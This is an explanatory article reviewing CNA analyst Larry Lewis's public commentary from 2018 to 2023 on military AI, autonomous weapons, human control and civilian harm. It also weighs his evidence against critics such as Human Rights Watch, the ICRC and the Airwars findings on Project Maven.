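# Larry Lewis's public commentary on military AI, autonomous weapons and civilian protection

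## Who Larry Lewis is and what he has written for the public

Larry Lewis is an American analyst who studies how armed forces unintentionally kill civilians and how they can do so less often. He works at CNA, a US non-profit research organisation that works mostly for the Navy and the Defense Department. Since 2018 he has also written for the public about artificial intelligence in war, on which he holds an unusual position. He thinks AI could spare many civilians, whereas campaign groups that share his concern for them have mostly wanted to restrict autonomous weapons. He also thinks that having a person pull the trigger is a weak safeguard, and that governments, including his own, promised to make military AI safe and then did little about it.

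### Career

Lewis trained as a chemist, earning a doctorate from Rice University, and then moved from analyzing laboratory data to analyzing combat data. "The world is now my laboratory," he said in *Larry Lewis*, a 2021 profile in AI Magazine. For about ten years he led many of the Defense Department's Joint Lessons Learned studies and did most of the writing. In these studies, analysts review past operations, look for recurring mistakes, and recommend changes in tactics or training.

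The best known is the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, which Lewis wrote with Sarah Sewall of Harvard for Generals David Petraeus and Stanley McChrystal and Admiral Eric Olson of Special Operations Command. An older CNA staff page, *Larry Lewis*, quotes Petraeus calling it "the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection." Lewis also wrote a 2012 report for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the lessons of a decade of war.

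From 2015 to 2017, Lewis was the State Department's senior adviser on civilian protection. There he helped write President Obama's 2016 executive order on civilian casualties and joined the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. He also spent two years trying, without success, to get the Saudi-led coalition to kill fewer civilians in its air war in Yemen. The Trump administration dismissed him in 2017, according to EA WorldView's summary of a profile by Samuel Oakford in The Atlantic.

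He then founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI, which he still called "our new center" in a February 2018 radio interview. His first public article on AI came three months later.

Descriptions of his current job differ because some are out of date. Just Security's author page, *Larry Lewis*, lists him as the center's director. His employer's current biography, CNA's *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, describes him as the center's founder and says he leads Defense Department projects on AI safety and the responsible use of autonomous systems. Lawfare's *Larry Lewis* adds that he leads CNA's program on civilian harm mitigation, which covers the steps a military takes, beyond what the law requires, to prevent, detect, learn from and respond to harm to civilians. His title is principal research scientist.

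Almost all of this comes from CNA or from Lewis. That hardly matters for his job titles, but it matters more for the claim in AI Magazine (2021), based on an interview with him, that the military acted on his recommendations and civilian casualties fell as a result.

### CNA and who pays for its work

CNA runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy's research centre, and its analysts have collected data alongside US forces in every major conflict since the Second World War. The clients and partners listed on CNA's *Civilian Harm Mitigation* page include the Pentagon's office for special operations and low-intensity conflict, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The special operations office asked for the study *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in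 Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), which looked at how the United States might protect civilians in a big conventional war.

The government whose strikes Lewis examines is also his customer, but he still criticizes it publicly. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, he wrote in Just Security's *Hidden Negligence* that the strike was typical of two decades in which the Defense Department had not taken enough care. Two senior commanders denied that there was any systemic problem. Lewis disagreed in the PBS television segment *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, saying that he had seen the same patterns in thousands of strikes.

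If the money has an influence, it is more likely to be on which questions get asked. A military client wants to know how to use AI with less harm to civilians, and the CNA reports mostly discuss that, with less on whether to use AI at all.

A second worry is that outsiders who doubt Lewis's findings have no rival body of work to compare them with. CNA says it has led or contributed to every US assessment of civilian harm mitigation, and Lewis complained to AI Magazine that nobody else had done this kind of analysis.

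Lewis's CNA reports resemble his signed articles more than their official appearance suggests. CNA publishes *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis 2018) in a series with a standing disclaimer that the opinions are the author's and not necessarily those of CNA or the Navy. The disclaimer applies even though Lewis did the work under a federal contract, a CNA executive vice president approved it, and it has a document number, footnotes and recommendations. His 2019 article for the online magazine War on the Rocks ends with a similar statement that the opinions are his alone and not necessarily those of CNA or its sponsors. His 2018 article for the trade publication Breaking Defense has no disclaimer, only a line about his job.

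Lewis's reports mainly have more room for evidence than his articles, but he reuses text between them. The section on "AI for Good in War" in his August 2018 report repeats much of an article he had published in May, partly word for word, so the report cannot count as separate support for the article.

### The weapons, the software and the law

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition, so it is hard to say even whether such weapons exist. In August 2018 Lewis wrote that no American system had yet met the conditions for senior review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive sets conditions for approving such weapons but does not ban them. A computer scientist whom campaigners had recruited to their cause wrote in a later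 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), that the weapons already existed and that armed forces were using them in current conflicts.

A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that proposes or ranks targets, or other options, for a person to decide on. The most discussed examples are Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites media reports that they analyse large intelligence datasets and help to generate strike decisions, and that they may have contributed to the very high number of civilian deaths. Militaries also already use AI for intelligence gathering, surveillance and logistics, according to *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025).

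Lewis saw early that this kind of software deserved more attention. In the August 2018 report, he pointed out that diplomats were arguing about autonomous weapons while the US military was already using AI through Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that scanned drone video and suggested which objects were people, buildings or vehicles. Eight years later, a writer in Just Security, reviewing bills before Congress, was still explaining that autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can affect civilians.

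Human control means that people direct the use of force. Almost everyone in the debate accepts this requirement, but they disagree about where in the process people must exercise control. One view is that a person must approve each attack. Another is that people exercise control earlier and more broadly, when they test a weapon, train its operators, write the rules of engagement and choose where and when to send it. Lewis took the second view in *Redefining Human Control*, a CNA report from March 2018. Human Rights Watch has spent more than a decade studying what happens when people lose meaningful control over decisions to use force. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it applies that concern to software that helps militaries pick targets, decide how much force an attack needs and estimate how many civilians the attack is likely to hurt.

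Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, come up throughout. Suppose fighters park a rocket launcher beside a clinic.

- **Distinction**: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. The launcher is a lawful target and the clinic is not.
- **Proportionality**: the commander must call off the attack if the expected harm to the patients would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
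- **Precaution**: even when the attack passes that test, the commander must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking that the launcher is not a water truck, choosing a smaller bomb, or waiting until it drives away.

The example also shows the two ways that, according to Lewis, accidental civilian deaths usually happen. The pilot might mistake a water truck for a launcher and bomb it, which is misidentification, or hit the launcher and kill patients in the blast, which is collateral damage.

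These rules leave a lot open, including how much harm to count. Experts disagreed about this at a 2024 roundtable that Lewis attended. *Minimizing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Greenberg 2024) summarizes the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals. Some participants wanted to keep proportionality narrow, arguing that a commander who had to add up every knock-on effect of an attack could never reach a judgement. Others answered that a military that ignores the loss of a power grid will learn nothing from causing it.

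The rule that matters most to Lewis's case is precaution, the duty to take active steps to protect civilians. CNA (2022) argued that the AI debate had neglected this duty while dealing with the duty not to direct attacks at civilians. If the only question is whether a machine will attack the wrong people, AI can only look like a danger, but it might also help commanders spare civilians. Much of what Lewis recommends goes further than either duty, because a lawful strike can still kill people whom ten more minutes of watching would have saved.

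States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others want.

In a CNA statement to the CCW's expert group in August 2018, Lewis blamed the talks' slow progress on confusion, saying that the participants had not properly defined the problem and were "still talking past one another." Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, describes an impasse over whether to negotiate a binding treaty that would prohibit certain uses. Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because under a consensus rule a state that dislikes where the talks are heading has little reason to help settle a definition.

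### The articles

Lewis began in May 2018 with *AI-4-Good in War*, published in Just Security to coincide with a UN summit in Geneva on the good uses of AI. War was not on the summit's agenda. Six weeks later, he wrote *AI for Good in War; Beyond Google's 'Don't Be Evil'* (Lewis 2018) for Breaking Defense, after Google withdrew from Project Maven under pressure from employees. In December 2019, he criticized the Pentagon in *AI Safety*, a War on the Rocks article that drew on a CNA report from that year, *AI Safety: An Action Plan*. A month later, he challenged the campaign for a UN ban in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That article reached a wider audience when the technology site Slashdot ran a long extract under the title *Killer Robots Reconsidered*.

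Lewis co-wrote the two most recent for Articles of War, a blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point. *Technology, Humanity, and the End of War* (2021), written with three legal scholars, lists ways technology could help end a conflict, such as drones that watch a ceasefire line, blockchain records that both sides can trust, and biometrics that reunite families. It gives little evidence that any of these has shortened a war. In *Responsible AI Symposium* (early 2023), Lewis and Daphné Richemond-Barak, one of the three scholars, used the term "humanitarian AI" for military AI whose purpose is to protect civilians.

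They had just tested the idea on an audience at an intergovernmental summit in The Hague. Nearly everyone agreed that AI can reduce civilian harm in war, but 60% disagreed that it can help to end conflicts and keep the peace, which was the thesis of the 2021 article. The two authors attributed this to lack of time, since they had spent most of the session on evidence for the first claim. That may be right, but the audience had heard only one side's evidence, so its answers are a poor test of either claim.

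| Date | Outlet | Main readers | Main claim | Nearest CNA report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2018 | Just Security | National security lawyers and officials | AI could help militaries spare civilians | *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) |
| 29 June 2018 | Breaking Defense | Defence industry and the Pentagon | Technology firms should help to protect civilians in war | *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) |
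| 9 December 2019 | War on the Rocks | Officers and defence policy staff | The Pentagon has not kept its AI safety promises | *AI Safety: An Action Plan* (2019) |
| January 2020 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Slashdot extract) | Scientists and arms control readers | Calls for a ban are partly a false alarm | *Redefining Human Control* (2018) |
| 26 May 2021 | Articles of War | Military lawyers | Technology can help to end wars | *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) |
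| Early 2023 | Articles of War | Military lawyers | States should make humanitarian AI a priority | *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) |

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) is the report related to the last two articles, though it matches only loosely with the 2021 article, which came out first. Just Security also hosts a short 2021 summary with the same title, but it is a CNA document, not an article.

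The table omits Lewis's remarks to journalists and at public events, some of which are blunter than his writing. At an American University event in November 2018, for example, he said that having humans pull the trigger will not always give the best outcome, "because humans make mistakes." Such remarks help show what he means, but other people chose which ones to print.

A search found no signed articles by Lewis about AI from 2024 to 2026. His latest article in Just Security, from March 2024, is about Israel's efforts to limit civilian harm in Gaza, and the Lieber Institute's author page, *Dr Larry Lewis*, lists only the two joint articles. The search may have missed something, because author pages can be incomplete (Just Security's omits both his May 2018 article and *Hidden Negligence*). He has continued to speak publicly about civilian harm, including on a November 2025 panel about Gaza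 and urban warfare that Lawfare released as a podcast, *Lessons for Civilian Harm Mitigation in Urban Warfare, from Gaza and Beyond* (Anderson, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2026). The timing matters for judging his public argument that AI can protect civilians, because he made it between 2018 and early 2023, before the war in Gaza made AI targeting software front-page news.

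## The 2018 articles on using AI to protect civilians

Lewis's first article on AI, published in Just Security in May 2018, listed five ways in which AI might spare civilians: telling them apart from combatants, watching a target area for people the planners had missed, sending unmanned systems that can risk waiting, protecting water and power supplies, and training soldiers better. He gave each a line or two, and mentioned no past strike that any of them would have prevented and no existing tool.

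Lewis then tied these ideas to the news of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. About a dozen employees had resigned over the project, and some 4,000 had signed a petition against "warfare technology." In the Breaking Defense version, Lewis called the employees' concerns real but wrote that AI could also save lives, just as guided bombs and smaller bombs can limit the killing of bystanders. He invited Google to go beyond avoiding evil and lend its expertise to humanitarian goals in war. He dropped training from the list and added that CNA had studied civilian casualties extensively, his first reference to any evidence.

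Lewis later weakened the comparison with guided bombs. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, the 2022 CNA report, he and his colleague Andrew Ilachinski observed that militaries bought such bombs to hit targets more accurately, and that accuracy does not protect civilians whom the crew has mistaken for the enemy.

### How the five uses would work

The 2018 articles do not explain how AI would protect civilians. Most of that explanation comes from the 2022 report, which starts from the ways strikes go wrong.

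Distinction can fail when a crew misreads how people look or behave, or when it starts with the right target and then loses it, which CNA calls misassociation. For example, a drone following a fighter's car may lose sight of it and then follow a similar one. Software could compare the car on the screen with the one analysts originally identified and warn the crew if the two differ. It could also look for a red cross or red crescent, which crews sometimes miss because infrared cameras show colour poorly.

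To help keep behaviour from being misread, Lewis and Ilachinski want a civilian "pattern of life," a picture of ordinary activity around a target. Militaries already note when a suspect visits a place they link to the enemy, but they have no similar process for innocent places such as aid offices. As a result, a suspect's errands can add to suspicion but rarely reduce it.

The second use is detecting people who arrive near a target after the military has assessed the risk to civilians. Before a planned strike, staff estimate the likely civilian harm using images that may be weeks old, and they have no standard tool for checking whether the scene has changed since. One program would compare the old images with new ones and flag changes such as extra vehicles beside a house. Another would monitor the area around the target in the last moments before a strike, when drone operators often zoom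 in and lose sight of anyone approaching. Crews in Afghanistan dealt with this manually by zooming out before deciding to fire.

The third is waiting, which Lewis calls tactical patience. In the report's example, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and thought they might be planting a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to shoot at once, so they moved to another angle and saw two children. An unmanned aircraft can keep looking without putting a crew at risk, although the 2021 Kabul strike came from a drone. In Afghanistan, many of the urgent calls for air strikes also came from troops under fire, and the danger to them limits how long even an unmanned aircraft can wait.

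Software would map water and power networks, flag any strike that might cut them, and suggest another way to get the same military result. The 2022 report keeps the mapping and the warnings but drops most of the suggestions, because Lewis and Ilachinski decided that weighing tactical alternatives was too open-ended for AI. Mapping is also difficult, since aerial images don't show sewers.

The 2018 articles gave training the least attention, but the 2022 report returned to it, describing software that writes exercise scenarios and plays an unpredictable enemy. The need for training seems real. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, a 2023 law article by Margulies, cites a RAND Corporation finding that training in avoiding civilian harm is "negligible" in many US combatant commands. Margulies calls RAND independent, but Lewis co-wrote that study with five others.

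### The incidents, and the tests nobody ran

CNA began by studying friendly fire. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces caused a significant share of their own casualties, its analysts learned to reconstruct such accidents in detail. In 2003 they applied the method to real cases in Iraq. One of these also harmed civilians, because a pilot had linked information about a threat to the wrong location.

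Larger numbers came from military records. Commanders in Iraq started counting civilians shot at checkpoints and near convoys in 2004. International forces in Afghanistan started a spreadsheet in late 2008, originally to rebut accusations. It recorded the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. CNA analysts corrected the entries and added operational records, press reports and information from civil society where they had it. They later studied Mosul, Raqqa, Somalia and the Saudi-led air war in Yemen.

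The reported size of the collection varies. The 2022 report gives "several thousand" incidents in the summary and "about 2,000" in the body, while a February 2023 CNA summary gives over 2,000. The categories also change. An October 2021 CNA summary sorts the incidents into three types of collateral damage (harm the planners expected, harm to civilians they did not know about, and weapon effects they did not foresee) and two types of misidentification. By 2023 there are 12 "pathways to harm," and CNA states that AI could at least partly reduce all of them.

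The most useful finding is an older one about US forces in Afghanistan, who had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. In about half the cases, according to CNA, the people the crew aimed at were themselves civilians, which helps to explain why precautions from 2006 to 2008 had failed. After commanders changed their orders in response to CNA's analysis, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year. This is decent evidence that a military should find out why it kills civilians, but the remedy was new orders to troops, so we learn little from it about AI.

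The coding is harder to check because Lewis and Ilachinski describe the causes with examples but do not say how many incidents fell under each one, how they chose the incidents, or whether two analysts working separately would have classified them alike. The collection also cannot include strikes that left no record. If those are disproportionately cases where the crew never realised it had hit civilians, the true mix of causes could be quite different.

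The report makes a bigger leap in moving from the causes of civilian harm to software that might reduce it. One grid matches 33 classes of AI application with steps for protecting civilians, and a second matches the same classes with nine ways of reducing harm. The two authors filled in both grids using their own judgement, as they acknowledge. They then applied the second grid to the Kabul strike. They concluded that an alert about people entering the area might have allowed more time, and that data on civilian patterns of life might have suggested an innocent reason for the driver's stop at an aid organisation.

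They overstate this by calling it a validating step, because once the cause of an accident is known, it is easy to pick a tool that would have caught it. A real test would run the software on old footage, including footage of strikes that went well, and count the false alarms. The only tests the report mentions are Australian field experiments on recognising protective symbols, and it gives no error rates for them. Lewis continued to write publicly on the subject after the war in Gaza began. In *Could Emerging Technologies Have Helped to Avoid the Tragic Killing*, Lewis and Richemond-Barak (2024) asked a similar question about seven aid workers killed there.

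Margulies uses the CNA report in a legal argument. A planner who relies on a blurry video may break no law if nothing better is available, even when the state could easily have supplied it. Margulies argues that the state's duty of "constant care" for civilians covers such failures and requires systematic efforts to fix them, including access to better technology. On this reading, some of what Lewis recommends as good practice is already a legal obligation, although a state can meet it by acting in good faith.

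### From sparing civilians to ending wars

The two Articles of War posts extend the idea from single strikes to whole conflicts. The 2021 post describes technology helping in stages. While the fighting continues, drones and machine learning give commanders an accurate picture of it. Two armies that each believe they are winning a region may discover that they are deadlocked and start to talk. Sensors then give the negotiators a common set of facts.

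The first step is doubtful, because accurate information will also show some armies that they are winning, which gives them a reason to carry on. Blockchain makes a record hard to alter afterwards, but it doesn't correct an entry that was false from the start.

Lewis and Richemond-Barak's 2023 poll in The Hague does not settle much. They reported in Articles of War that 60% of the audience doubted that AI can help to end wars, but only 40% agreed that it brings civilians more concerns than opportunities. They took the near-unanimous vote on reducing civilian harm as a sign that evidence can overcome a natural resistance to the idea. But people voted during the presentation, so there was no earlier vote to compare it with. Lewis and Richemond-Barak also did not report how many people voted, and those who attend a session on humanitarian AI may well have liked the idea already.

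### What an alert could do, and how it could fail

As an invented example, suppose a military plans 1,000 strikes, 50 of them near civilians nobody has noticed. A program catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. That makes 45 true alerts, 95 false ones and 5 misses. If crews hold fire after every true alert, the number of strikes near unnoticed civilians falls from 50 to 5.

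That would be a wonderful result, and it would require no treaty or change of policy. But an alert about bystanders addresses only one kind of error. If the same 1,000 strikes include another 50 aimed at civilians whom the crew has mistaken for fighters, the alert does not help those civilians, and the total falls from 100 to 55. The gain on bystanders can also disappear in several ways.

| Invented case | Strikes | True alerts | False alerts | Strikes that still hit unnoticed civilians |
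|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Crews heed every alert | 1,000 | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| Ten times as many strikes | 10,000 | 450 | 950 | 50 |
| Crews ignore a third of alerts | 1,000 | 45 | 95 | 20 |
| Poor images, so the program catches only 60% | 1,000 | 30 | 95 | 20 |

With ten times as many strikes, the misses return to 50. The error rate is still only a tenth of what it was, so a commander who watched the rate alone would think the program was a great success. CNA recommends tracking both the rate and the number of misses. If the program catches only 60% of errors, two and a half times as many strikes is enough to cancel the gain.

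The same software can find civilians or targets, and militaries have mainly wanted it to find targets. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Maven began as a video analysis tool and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. Palantir had by then taken over from Google. By 2026 Maven had supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. Citing press reports, Assaad and Dorsey attribute part of the civilian harm in Gaza to inaccurate software designed to produce targets in large numbers.

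The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 in the two years before Maven arrived to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Deaths per strike therefore rose by about a third, so more frequent strikes alone would not explain the increase in deaths.

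Looser rules are another possible cause. The Intercept reported in 2020 that President Trump had removed a requirement in March 2017 of near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not hurt civilians. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the looser rules. Somalia is also a poor test of Lewis's proposal, because Maven was used there to find enemies and he wanted software that identifies people to avoid hitting. It is better evidence that a military buys software for finding enemies before it buys the kind Lewis proposed.

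**Over-reliance.** In the example, 95 of the 140 alerts are false, so crews would have good reason to ignore some alerts. If they ignore a third, 20 strikes hit unnoticed civilians instead of 5. Crews could also make the opposite mistake and assume that no alert means no civilians. Suppose they used to spot civilians themselves before another 100 planned strikes and hold fire. If they now leave that to the program, it misses the civilians in 10 of those cases, and the number of strikes that hit unnoticed civilians rises from 5 to 15.

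A correct detection can still lead to an attack on civilians, as it did during the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi describes how Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander took it for a threat and called in an attack on it. The survivor, whom NPR had interviewed earlier, was a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and two of his friends were killed. Lewis's alert is supposed to make the same kind of detection, by noticing a vehicle that has wandered into the area.

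Human approval gave no protection there. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lewis would presumably agree, as he has never put much faith in the person firing the weapon.

**Poor data.** Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that captures every aspect of a battlefield. They think tests may miss, among other things, civilians passing through, who are the people the alert is meant to protect. Margulies notes that the Air Force's inspector general blamed the Kabul strike partly on a lack of high-resolution video and partly on confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. An alert would have had to work from the same video, and the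 people affected by that bias would have had to believe it.

Lewis has a partial answer on data. The 2023 CNA summary promotes a system, led by the US aid agency USAID, through which hospitals, aid groups and others could report their locations directly to military computers. That might have helped in Kunduz, where a US attack hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015. But it depends on aid groups trusting armed forces with their locations, and CNA acknowledges that they often don't.

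In both 2018 articles, he generally proposed teaming people with machines so that each covers the other's weaknesses. In Just Security he compared this to centaur chess, in which a person and a program play as a pair. He also argued that the risks of military AI need their own safeguards, a "safety net" that he discussed again in his 2020 Bulletin article. Teaming is a sensible way to handle the false alarms, since a person can recheck 140 flagged strikes more easily than 1,000. It helps much less with tempo, because more strikes leave less time to recheck each one.

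The chess comparison also omits that a human and a machine get better at chess by finding out who won. Militaries often do not find out whom they killed, and CNA itself notes that they do not correct their models of collateral damage against the results of real strikes. After the 2019 raid, the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Unless someone investigates strikes like that one, neither the crew nor the software can learn that the vehicle was carrying farm workers.

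## The 2020 Bulletin article on banning autonomous weapons

In a 2020 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lewis wrote that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons were "in some respects raising a false alarm." Two months earlier, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told a forum in Paris that machines able to kill without human intervention were "politically unacceptable and morally despicable." By late 2019, thirty countries wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020).

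His argument, in the extract that Slashdot published, goes roughly like this:

1. Soldiers make mistakes that kill civilians. In more than 1,000 incidents, Lewis found that they had either missed signs that civilians were present or taken civilians for combatants.
2. AI could help to prevent both mistakes.
3. So weapons that use AI may make war less dangerous for civilians.
4. People who want a ban see only the danger, so their alarm is partly false.

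Lewis hedged this claim with "may" and "in some respects," and asked only that people discuss the possibility. He had been blunter in Geneva in April 2018, when he called a complete ban a mistake, according to a CNA news release (2018).

Lewis's example of a helpful weapon is a ground-launched, sensor-fused munition. A person chooses the area, and the munition's sensors search it for the intended target. If they don't find it, the munition deactivates itself. Lewis thought this could be safer than a traditional air bombardment, and it probably would be, since bombs explode whether or not the enemy is still there.

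But the munition's ability to switch itself off protects civilians only when its sensors correctly find no target. If the sensors mistake a farm truck for a military one, the munition attacks it. Bombardment is also an easy standard to beat. A commander could often use a guided weapon aimed by a person instead, but the extract does not compare the munition with such a weapon.

### The report behind the article

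Lewis made the fuller case in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, March 2018). He disputed the view, held by many participants in the Geneva talks, that civilians would be safe if a person made the final decision to fire. He cited six incidents in which people had been in charge. Three harmed civilians in Afghanistan, and three were friendly fire in Iraq in 2003, when such incidents caused 17% of American casualties.

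In Kunar in 2011, American soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles on a nearby ridge for men digging. The girls looked like men to the soldiers because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass, and one seemed to have a weapon. The commander approved an attack that killed one girl and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17.

Kunar supports Lewis's point well, but two of his other cases fit it less well. In Uruzgan in 2010, a Predator drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and decided that they were hostile. Analysts watching the video told the crew that there were children, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. (CNA's news release misdates the attack to 2003 and says that the crew failed to see the children,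 which hides the more useful lesson that the analysts had seen them.) The helicopter pilots were the only safeguard that worked that day, and they stopped firing when they noticed people in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear, too late for many of the victims.

The other awkward case is a Patriot air defence battery that shot down a US Navy jet in Iraq in 2003 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the battery to a mode that let it fire without checking the available information, and it fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot. Lewis used this as an example of human error. The operator did make an error, but only after the system had misidentified the jet, so the incident is at least as good an argument against trusting software to pick targets.

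Lewis's best evidence is his comparison of drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. Drones had ten times the rate of incidents that harmed civilians, even though they had sharp cameras and small, accurate weapons, and some commentators called their strikes "surgical." He blamed a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and a belief that such a precise weapon needed less care. He cautioned that the figure applied only to that period and setting.

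Lewis concluded that militaries should exercise human control throughout the targeting process. After 2009, for example, commanders in Afghanistan placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need of artillery and bombs. This left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure, and civilian casualties fell without any apparent cost to the missions. Lewis wanted a similar "safety net" for autonomous weapons, with precautions at each stage:

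| Stage | Lewis's proposal |
|---|---|
| Law and policy | Review whether each new weapon is legal, and set national rules for buying and using autonomous weapons |
| Testing | Develop new tests for systems that adapt and are hard to predict |
| Choice of setting | Start where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence, and learn from that before trying harder settings |
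| Planning | Learn what normal civilian life looks like near the target, and use AI to predict wider damage, such as the loss of a water supply |
| Attack | Wait if possible, look again for civilians, and consider whether the target is a mistake |
| After the attack | Collect lessons, and compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people |

These precautions are sensible and go beyond what the law requires. Lewis defended the extra caution by citing a study of self-driving cars, which were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash but never at fault. People drove into them even though they obeyed the rules. He wanted an equivalent of defensive driving for weapons.

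Lewis acknowledged, though, that the tests the net relies on did not exist. Its last stage is also weak, because collecting lessons and comparing error rates do not require anyone to investigate a particular strike or take responsibility for it.

### What Lewis told diplomats, and what changed in the article

Lewis took the report to Geneva in April 2018, at an event he held with Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who also saw the whole targeting process as a means of human control. He described the Patriot and Uruzgan cases and, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), suggested that broader human involvement might work better than having people decide the final engagement. He also hoped AI could prevent damage to water supplies, and cited a 2017 air strike on a bridge in Raqqa as an example of such damage. Nobody reported civilian deaths from the strike, but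 the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and an estimated 200,000 people lost access to safe water.

Lewis returned on 29 August. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists his centre last among the many speakers that day. By then some campaigners wanted to drop the vocabulary he favoured. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts, told the meeting it was pleased that states were moving away from vague terms such as "the wider loop" (ICRAC 2018). It wanted them to concentrate on the critical functions, such as how a weapon selects a target.

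The group had a point, because "control throughout the process" can mean either that earlier checks supplement the final human decision or that they make it unnecessary. Lewis's report recommends that diplomats consider control "not just" at the final decision but across the targeting cycle, which fits the first reading. CNA's publicity for the report describes him as proposing a safety net "rather than" a focus on the final decision, which sounds more like the second.

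The Bulletin extract keeps the report's discussion of human error and the two kinds of mistake. It replaces the six detailed cases with a total of more than 1,000 incidents, which is more impressive but harder to check. It does not mention that drones did worse than crewed aircraft, or that people can trust a machine too much. It describes the munition as attacking "enemy fighters," whereas the report treats aircraft, missiles and armoured vehicles as the easier targets and warns against expecting a weapon to recognise people unless it was designed to. These changes all make AI weapons sound safer than they do in the report.

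### The case for a ban

Two months before Lewis's article, the Bulletin had published the opposite view. Bergstrom (2019), in *The United States should drop its opposition to a killer robot treaty*, began with weapons that humanitarian law already bans or regulates, including landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and exploding bullets. These precedents are a good reply to anyone who thinks a treaty is unrealistic, but they are weaker evidence that autonomous weapons should be banned or regulated too. Lawmakers objected to blinding lasers because of the injuries they cause, whereas an autonomous weapon may fire an ordinary missile.

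Other critics do explain what is wrong with autonomy itself. Heller (2023) challenges them in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, but his way of sorting their objections is useful for judging Lewis too. He separates critics who think the weapons will have bad results, for instance because machines lack human understanding and compassion, from those who think letting a machine kill is wrong whatever the results.

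Better accuracy could answer the objections about results. In August 2018, ICRAC (2018) said there was "absolutely no evidence" that autonomous weapons would be able to comply with the law of war. That was a fair challenge, and good test results would meet it. The incidents Lewis describes are also a decent reply to the objection about compassion. Nothing suggests that the soldiers in Kunar lacked it. They did not know they were looking at children, and with a better sensor they might have.

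Accuracy does not answer the moral objections. In a 2018 document that the Arms Control Association reprinted in part, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worried that people would lose their agency in decisions to use force, moral responsibility would become diffuse, and victims would lose their dignity. It thought these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people. Lewis did not try to settle the question. He cited two philosophers, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who see no moral dilemma if the weapons put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do. He added that the law might then require states to use them as a feasible precaution. This argument assumes that risk matters most, which critics like the ICRC deny.

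Accountability is a harder case. Human Rights Watch (2020) warned that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. Human Rights Watch (2018) had already told the Geneva talks that blaming a person for a robot's unforeseeable actions would often be unfair, and that people should therefore keep control over individual attacks. A more accurate weapon would cause fewer such deaths, but each one would raise the same problem. Lewis could reply that soldiers often escape liability already, because the law does not treat an honest mistake as a war crime. That is true, but an investigator can still ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired.

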